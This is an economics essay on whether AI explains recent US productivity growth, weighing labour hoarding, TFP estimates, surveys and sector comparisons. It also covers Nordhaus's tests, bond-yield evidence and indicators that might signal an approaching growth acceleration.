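Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who described the productivity J-curve, argued in February 2026 that the gains from AI had become visible. BLS had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). He concluded that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase".

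The new job figures support this only modestly. The United States has about 159 million jobs, so lowering the count by 403,000 raises output per worker by a quarter of 1 per cent. The first official figures for the fourth quarter showed business output, a narrower measure than GDP, growing by a less impressive 2.6 per cent. The Decoder pointed out that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm. Brynjolfsson himself urged caution, calling productivity figures "famously volatile" in a passage that Slashdot quotes.

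Furman and Imas came to share Brynjolfsson's view that AI was starting to affect the national figures, but Furman thinks the effect is small. In July he said that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Growth of 2.2 instead of 1.5 per cent a year has made output per hour nearly 5 per cent higher than it would otherwise be, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of the improvement. Furman expects future productivity growth of about 2.5 per cent, not the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

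### Timing and other causes

Productivity growth picked up before firms used much generative AI. Syverson, another of the economists behind the J-curve, dates the faster growth from mid-2022, months before ChatGPT's release. AI investment was then still tiny relative to the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the improvement probably has older causes and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show, according to the Greek business site Newmoney.

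Syverson notes that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often as the economy recovered from the pandemic, which could raise productivity by moving workers to better-run firms. Newmoney's article adds remote work, digital record-keeping and low unemployment, which makes workers expensive and encourages employers to use fewer of them. These causes fit the timing better than AI does, but nobody has measured their separate effects well enough to show that they explain the whole increase. AI could have replaced them as the cause later, but the national figures do not yet clearly show this, because year-on-year growth slowed from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent during 2026 as more people used AI.

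CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck, offers another explanation, arguing that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the number fall. If a firm that needs 100 workers keeps 105 through a slump and then does not replace five who leave, its output per worker rises by 5 per cent. This gain happens once and requires no new technology.

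Luck finds that labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013 to 2019, while output growth has barely changed. In the computer boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. Hours growth also slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. The release of surplus workers is a plausible explanation for 2022 to 2024, the last year in Luck's industry data. It becomes less convincing with each further year of fast productivity growth, because firms can release those workers only once.

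Lower immigration is another reason for the slow growth in hours. The research firm Gavekal thinks a shortage of workers explains why GDP growth has stayed near its 20-year average of 2.3 per cent despite higher productivity (Exame, *Crescimento artificial*, 2026). The November jobs report fits this account, since unemployment fell to 4 per cent even though employers cut 6,000 jobs (REBusinessOnline, *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, 2026). A shortage of workers does not raise productivity by itself, because output normally falls too. But output per hour rises if each remaining worker has more equipment, or if the missing workers would mostly have taken jobs with low output per hour.

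### Comparing industries and countries

If AI explained the improvement, productivity should have accelerated most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson compared each sector's AI use in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth since 2019. Sectors that used more AI did better on average, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception was retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms used AI. Without retail the link was more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a case from such a small sample because it doesn't fit.

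Other studies also give mixed results:

- At the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries produced most of the gains. Productivity grew faster where firms used more AI, but AI use explained little of the national improvement.
- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the pattern was much the same before generative AI.
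- Luck tried six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated up to 2024.
- *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that compiles US GDP, found that AI raised productivity. The result was less robust when its economists changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.
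- Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level’*.

These comparisons make it unlikely that AI caused most of the increase, but they could easily miss a contribution of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. They cover few industries, and much of the data predates the AI agents of 2026. The gains may also be recorded in the wrong industry. If a law firm pays a software company for AI and passes the savings on to its clients, the benefit may appear in the software company's output or in the clients' costs.

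European firms can buy the same AI systems as American firms, and most firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which included Britain and Germany, already used AI. Yet the French university ENS-PSL (2026) still described measurable national gains as something Europe had to work towards through better training, reorganisation and help for small firms. This suggests that something specific to the United States, such as its unusual labour market, explains much of its faster growth. The comparison is not decisive, because American firms may use AI more intensively or reorganise faster, as they seem to have done with earlier software.

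### Data centres and total factor productivity

AI also adds to GDP through spending on data centres, though statisticians subtract the imported part. Furman estimates that about 75 per cent of data-centre investment goes on imports, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. At that share, a $100 million project adds $25 million to US GDP.

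Furman nevertheless thinks the boom adds 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to growth. Direct spending on data centres probably accounts for less than half of that. In Krugman (2026), *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman*, Bernstein puts the industry's capital spending since 2024 at a little over $1 trillion. If three-quarters of it went abroad, the remaining quarter equals about 0.3 per cent of US output over those years. Furman's figure presumably also includes software, power stations and extra spending by people whose shares have risen. Soto and colleagues subtract imports quarter by quarter and find that the net contribution varies widely, because a surge in imported computers can offset much of the investment.

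This spending can raise output per hour in two ways. Installing expensive servers produces a lot of value for each hour of work, and once the servers are running, the economy has more capital per worker. Neither effect shows that an accountant or a nurse who uses AI gets more done. TFP is a better test because it excludes the contribution of capital.

The most widely used quarterly estimate of TFP comes from the economist John Fernald and the San Francisco Fed. It also adjusts for utilisation, meaning how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. A restaurant that serves more customers with the same cooks on a busy night has not become permanently more efficient. By this measure, TFP grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, as Luck points out, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told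 冯 that, by his own calculation, TFP growth turned negative in 2026.

These results are strong but not conclusive evidence against a broad AI boom before mid-2026. Statisticians cannot observe utilisation directly, so any error in estimating it leads to an error in TFP. Syverson says that TFP shows the same acceleration as output per hour, so the conclusion depends on which estimate is right. If Fernald's is right, the improvement comes mostly from additional capital per hour and temporary changes in utilisation.

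The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates the chance that a new period of high growth has begun. At the end of 2025, that chance was 57 per cent based on output per hour but 21 per cent based on TFP. When the bank's economists gave the model only the data up to 1997, output per hour also gave a stronger signal than TFP, although a boom was already under way. This precedent shows that weak TFP growth does not rule out a boom, but a single case can't show how often the same signals have appeared without one.

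### How much the hours saved could explain

A rough calculation sets a limit on what AI users could have contributed:

gain in output per hour ≈ share of workers using AI × share of their hours saved × share of saved time that produces output

Gallup finds that 16 per cent of US employees use AI at work every day and another 37 per cent use it less often. If daily users save an hour of each eight-hour day, the others save an hour a week, and both groups turn all of this time into extra output, output would rise by 2.9 per cent. Daily users would contribute 2.0 per cent (0.16 × 12.5 per cent) and the others 0.9 per cent (0.37 × 2.5 per cent).

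If output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2022 instead of 1.5 per cent, it is now about 2.6 per cent higher than it would have been. The generous assumptions could therefore explain the whole improvement. Saving an hour a day is plausible for keen users. Imas notes that in Danish workplaces with their own chatbots and training, 28 per cent of workers in exposed occupations used AI daily and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day.

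But many Americans in the second group use AI only a few times a year, and workers do not turn every saved hour into something their employer can sell. If they save half as much time and half of that time produces output, the gain falls to 0.7 per cent, or 0.2 percentage points a year, which is about a quarter of the improvement.

Surveys of executives give a similarly wide range. Yotzov and colleagues found an average gain of about 0.1 per cent a year. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Their answers implied that AI had raised productivity by 0.4 to 0.8 per cent in 2025, depending on the industry, and they expected roughly twice as much in 2026. Productivity growth in 2025 was 1 percentage point above its 2007–2019 average, so if the higher survey is right, AI was a major cause of that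 year's faster growth. The industry comparisons and the weak TFP figures fit the lower survey better.

### What the statistics miss

Official figures could understate AI's benefits. They leave out most of the value of free chatbots. The American research organisation RAND notes that statisticians may also treat a better product as merely a more expensive one, and so overestimate inflation and underestimate output. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* adds that the time engineers spend building a free service still counts as hours worked, so a useful free product can lower measured productivity. The paper responds to Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who says that the payoff from AI "remains a forecast rather than an observation".

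The argument is right about free services, but economists have overused it before. Many attributed the productivity slowdown after 2004 to the uncounted value of free internet services, until Syverson's analysis cast doubt on that explanation, according to Equitable Growth's *Why the mismeasurement explanation for the U.S. productivity slowdown misses the mark*. If free chatbots are valuable, AI has benefited Americans more than the official figures show, but uncounted benefits can't explain why the official growth rate rose.

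Imas reports that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the level of US TFP would be 15.9 per cent higher if it included unmeasured investment tied to computers and software. Furman sees a similar pattern with AI. Some firms have become less productive because they employ many people to work out how to use it, while perhaps a tenth of firms already make large gains. If spending on reorganisation is growing fast, the J-curve is consistent with a real contribution from AI despite flat TFP, but it does not establish the size of that contribution.

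### Labour's share of output

Workers received 53.0 per cent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the BLS series began in 1947. This labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, both adjusted for inflation. Over the year, output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent and real hourly pay by 1.0 per cent. If consumer prices and the prices of business output rose equally fast, that gap lowered the share by about 0.6 percentage points.

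Economists would expect labor's share of income to fall if machines were taking over work, since more income would go to the owners of machines. But the share began to decline around 2000, long before generative AI, and other causes can produce the same result. Employers may have more power to hold down pay, or profits may be growing for reasons unrelated to automation. Luck's explanation also fits, because a firm that sheds surplus workers without losing output pays less in wages for the same sales. The record low shows that workers have received less than a proportional share of recent growth. The decline would be better evidence of automation if it were largest in the industries that use AI most and if pay there fell behind output after firms adopted it.

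## How an approaching acceleration could be detected

A few years of fast growth would not settle the dispute, because quick adoption of AI would raise growth for a while whichever side is right. Forecasters who expect steady growth think the rate would then fall back towards 2 per cent, while those who expect acceleration think it would keep rising.

The hyperbolic formula, in which 1/g falls by B every year, indicates roughly how soon the two paths would separate. With a B of 0.55, Roodman's estimate from history, an economy that starts at 2 per cent growth would be growing at 2.6 per cent a year after 20 years and 3.6 per cent after 40. For the same economy to reach 30 per cent growth within ten years, B would have to be about 4.7. Even then, growth would be only 3.8 per cent after five years and 5.8 per cent after seven.

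Ordinary fluctuations in growth can hide differences of this size for some time. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall within 1.7 percentage points of the midpoint of its range. With fluctuations that large, the fastest path would be distinguishable after about seven years, three years before growth reached 30 per cent. On the path with a B of 0.55, even ten-year averages would take about 40 years to be distinguishable. Economists have therefore looked for signs that might appear before growth changes.

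### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed seven signs of an approaching acceleration. A later version appeared in a journal (Nordhaus 2021). He uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20 per cent a year, a much lower threshold than infinite output.

His tests are based on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else. If this elasticity is above 1, cheaper computing takes a growing share of spending, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent, and growth accelerates as the capital improves. If it is below 1, weak links limit growth. The table gives his results for the United States.

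| Sign of acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose production improves fastest | no such shift overall | failed |
| Productivity growth rises | no acceleration | failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | a slow rise | passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a faster rate | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | failed |
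| Capital grows faster than output | the ratio of capital to output fell slightly | failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | passed |
| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | failed |

In Nordhaus's numerical example, growth takes off once capital receives about 80 per cent of income. He extended the two trends that had passed his tests and found that both would take about a century or more to reach that level. At its 1960 to 2012 pace, information capital would take about 140 years.

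Newer data strengthen both passing results. Labour's share of US business output fell to 53 per cent in 2026, leaving 47 per cent for capital and profits. If the share of capital and profits kept rising by 0.6 points a year, roughly its latest pace, it would reach 80 per cent in 55 years. Information capital may also be growing much faster than before. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. That equals about 1 per cent of the US capital stock, whereas information capital's share rose by only 0.1 points a year in Nordhaus's data. But some of the money goes on buildings or is spent abroad, and chips wear out quickly.

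The results of the failed productivity and wage tests have changed less. Output per hour has grown at about its long-run average rate since 2019, and real hourly pay has recently lagged behind productivity.

Nordhaus's dates are less useful than his list of signs, because a straight line drawn through the early part of an acceleration will always put the take-off too late. The capital-share test could also miss an acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can speed up while labour's share stays constant if machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset the falling cost of the old ones.

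### Real interest rates

Bond markets offer a test that looks further ahead. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard equation:

r = ρ + η · g

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. As before, ρ is people's impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is 1 per cent and η is 1, expected growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent, near the level in rich countries in 2023. Expected growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of 31 per cent. Fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save, so a rise would not show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

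Chow and colleagues checked the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecasts from economists in 89 countries also showed higher rates alongside higher expected growth. This is good evidence that the link holds for ordinary changes in growth, but none of these countries was expected to grow by anything like 30 per cent.

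Long-term bond yields rise only slightly when investors see a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that, within 30 years, they will be so rich that a bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them. They will pay about 10 per cent less for a 30-year bond, which raises its yield by 0.35 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance raises it by 2.3 points. A real rate near 2 per cent therefore suggests that few investors confidently expect explosive growth, but many could consider it possible.

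Uncertainty about growth also lowers real interest rates, because people save more when the future could turn out badly. If η is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the real rate falls by 2 points, which cancels the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields around 15 AI release dates in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days later. The simple equation implies that yields would have risen if investors had taken the new models as a sign of faster growth.

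The updated study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect AGI sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points.

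It would be odd if good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, and there are other explanations. AI may enrich people who own shares while leaving the typical buyer of safe bonds no better off. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but don't show whether investors expect it to raise growth.

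Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. *What next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) reports that the underlying real rate in advanced economies fell by about 5 percentage points over half a century, mainly because the supply of savings changed. US growth per person changed far less. Market rates have risen sharply more recently, but heavy government borrowing can cause that without any change in expected growth.

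Markets may also be wrong. An investor who foresees explosive growth gains little by betting on it, since the bet pays off when everyone is rich and extra money matters least. They would do better to spend more now, but that affects interest rates only if many people do it.

### What companies' investment implies

Companies that build data centres are betting much more directly on AI. The five in Wachter and Wachter's study invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026, equal to 2.4 per cent of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter calculate that such spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That rise would add a total of 5 percentage points to US GDP growth by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year.

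Their other scenarios reach up to 58 points by 2030, but assume a 50 per cent chance of another equally large breakthrough in each of two years. In the long run, their model gives expected growth of about 7 per cent a year, but a safe interest rate only half a point higher because the future is so uncertain. If they are right, bond yields would give little warning even of very fast growth.

The investment shows what a few companies expect, and they could all be wrong. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s, before many telecommunications companies failed. But the AI companies' expectations will be tested fairly soon. If the five companies kept doubling their spending every year, by 2029 it would exceed all private fixed investment in the United States today. Before then, either spending will slow or AI will have to generate far more income.

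### How long a record an observer needs

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much evidence it takes to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential progress. It models AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times, each raising capability by the same percentage, h. If progress is accelerating, each improvement also makes the next one arrive sooner on average.

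They give the observer every advantage. The observer sees each improvement as it happens, knows the initial pace, and knows how strong the acceleration would be if there were one. To limit the chance of error to 5 per cent either way, the observer needs approximately

3.2 / (B · ln(1 + h))^(2/3) improvements

The table uses a B of 0.39, which Li and colleagues take as an illustrative value from another model of AI research. The last column gives the expected time left before capability becomes infinite, as a share of the expected time at the start.

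| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | about 60% |
| 10% | about 30 | about a third |
| 100% | about 9 | about 9% |

A perfect observer can recognise an acceleration while most of the time remains if progress comes in many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few large ones. Early data are almost useless because accelerating and non-accelerating progress start out the same and the gaps between improvements vary randomly. The evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements, so the first half of the improvements provides only about an eighth of the evidence.

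Real observers would need more data. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an observer who does not know the initial pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect an acceleration as one who does. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough. Outsiders also see only published papers and new models, which differ greatly in importance. An AI company that logs its own improvements could detect an acceleration much sooner than economists who receive four GDP figures a year.

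Recognising an acceleration would still leave its timing uncertain. In one illustration, which they do not offer as a forecast, Li and colleagues vary the strength of the feedback over a plausible range. Among the cases that end in an explosion, half reach it within about 17 months, but 15 per cent take more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten.

### Indicators to watch

In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, GDP looks almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep a few tasks. The two futures differ in how fast machines take over the work that people still do. Health care and construction are good places to look for this difference, because much of their work is physical and hard to standardise.

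Measures of activity are easier to obtain than measures of results, but they can mislead. Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. This ratio does not show how much faster research progressed, because computing power was growing too.

The thresholds in the table are rough judgements based on the models described above. A single reading could have causes other than an approaching acceleration, so several indicators moving together for some years would be much stronger evidence.

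| Indicator | Recent or past reading | Would favour steady growth | Would favour acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in health care and construction | AI could speed up only about 10–30% of construction tasks, by the OECD economists' estimate | output per hour keeps growing by about 0.5% a year | output per hour grows by 5% a year or more as machines take over whole jobs |
| Research output per researcher | fell by about 5% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s | rises for a few years, then falls again | keeps rising when staff and computing power do not |
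| Machine capital's share of income | computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% to 3.0% | stays level or falls as computing gets cheaper | rises by a point or more a year |
| Share of tasks that only people can do | halved about every 41 years after 1950 | keeps halving every few decades | halves every three or four years |
| Supply of chips and energy | five companies' investment roughly doubled in 2026, by Wachter and Wachter's figures | growth slows once the data-centre boom ends | chips, electricity and factories all grow by about 30% a year |
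| Long-term real interest rates | about 2% in rich countries in 2023 | stay near 2%, though this is weak evidence | rise by several points without extra government borrowing |
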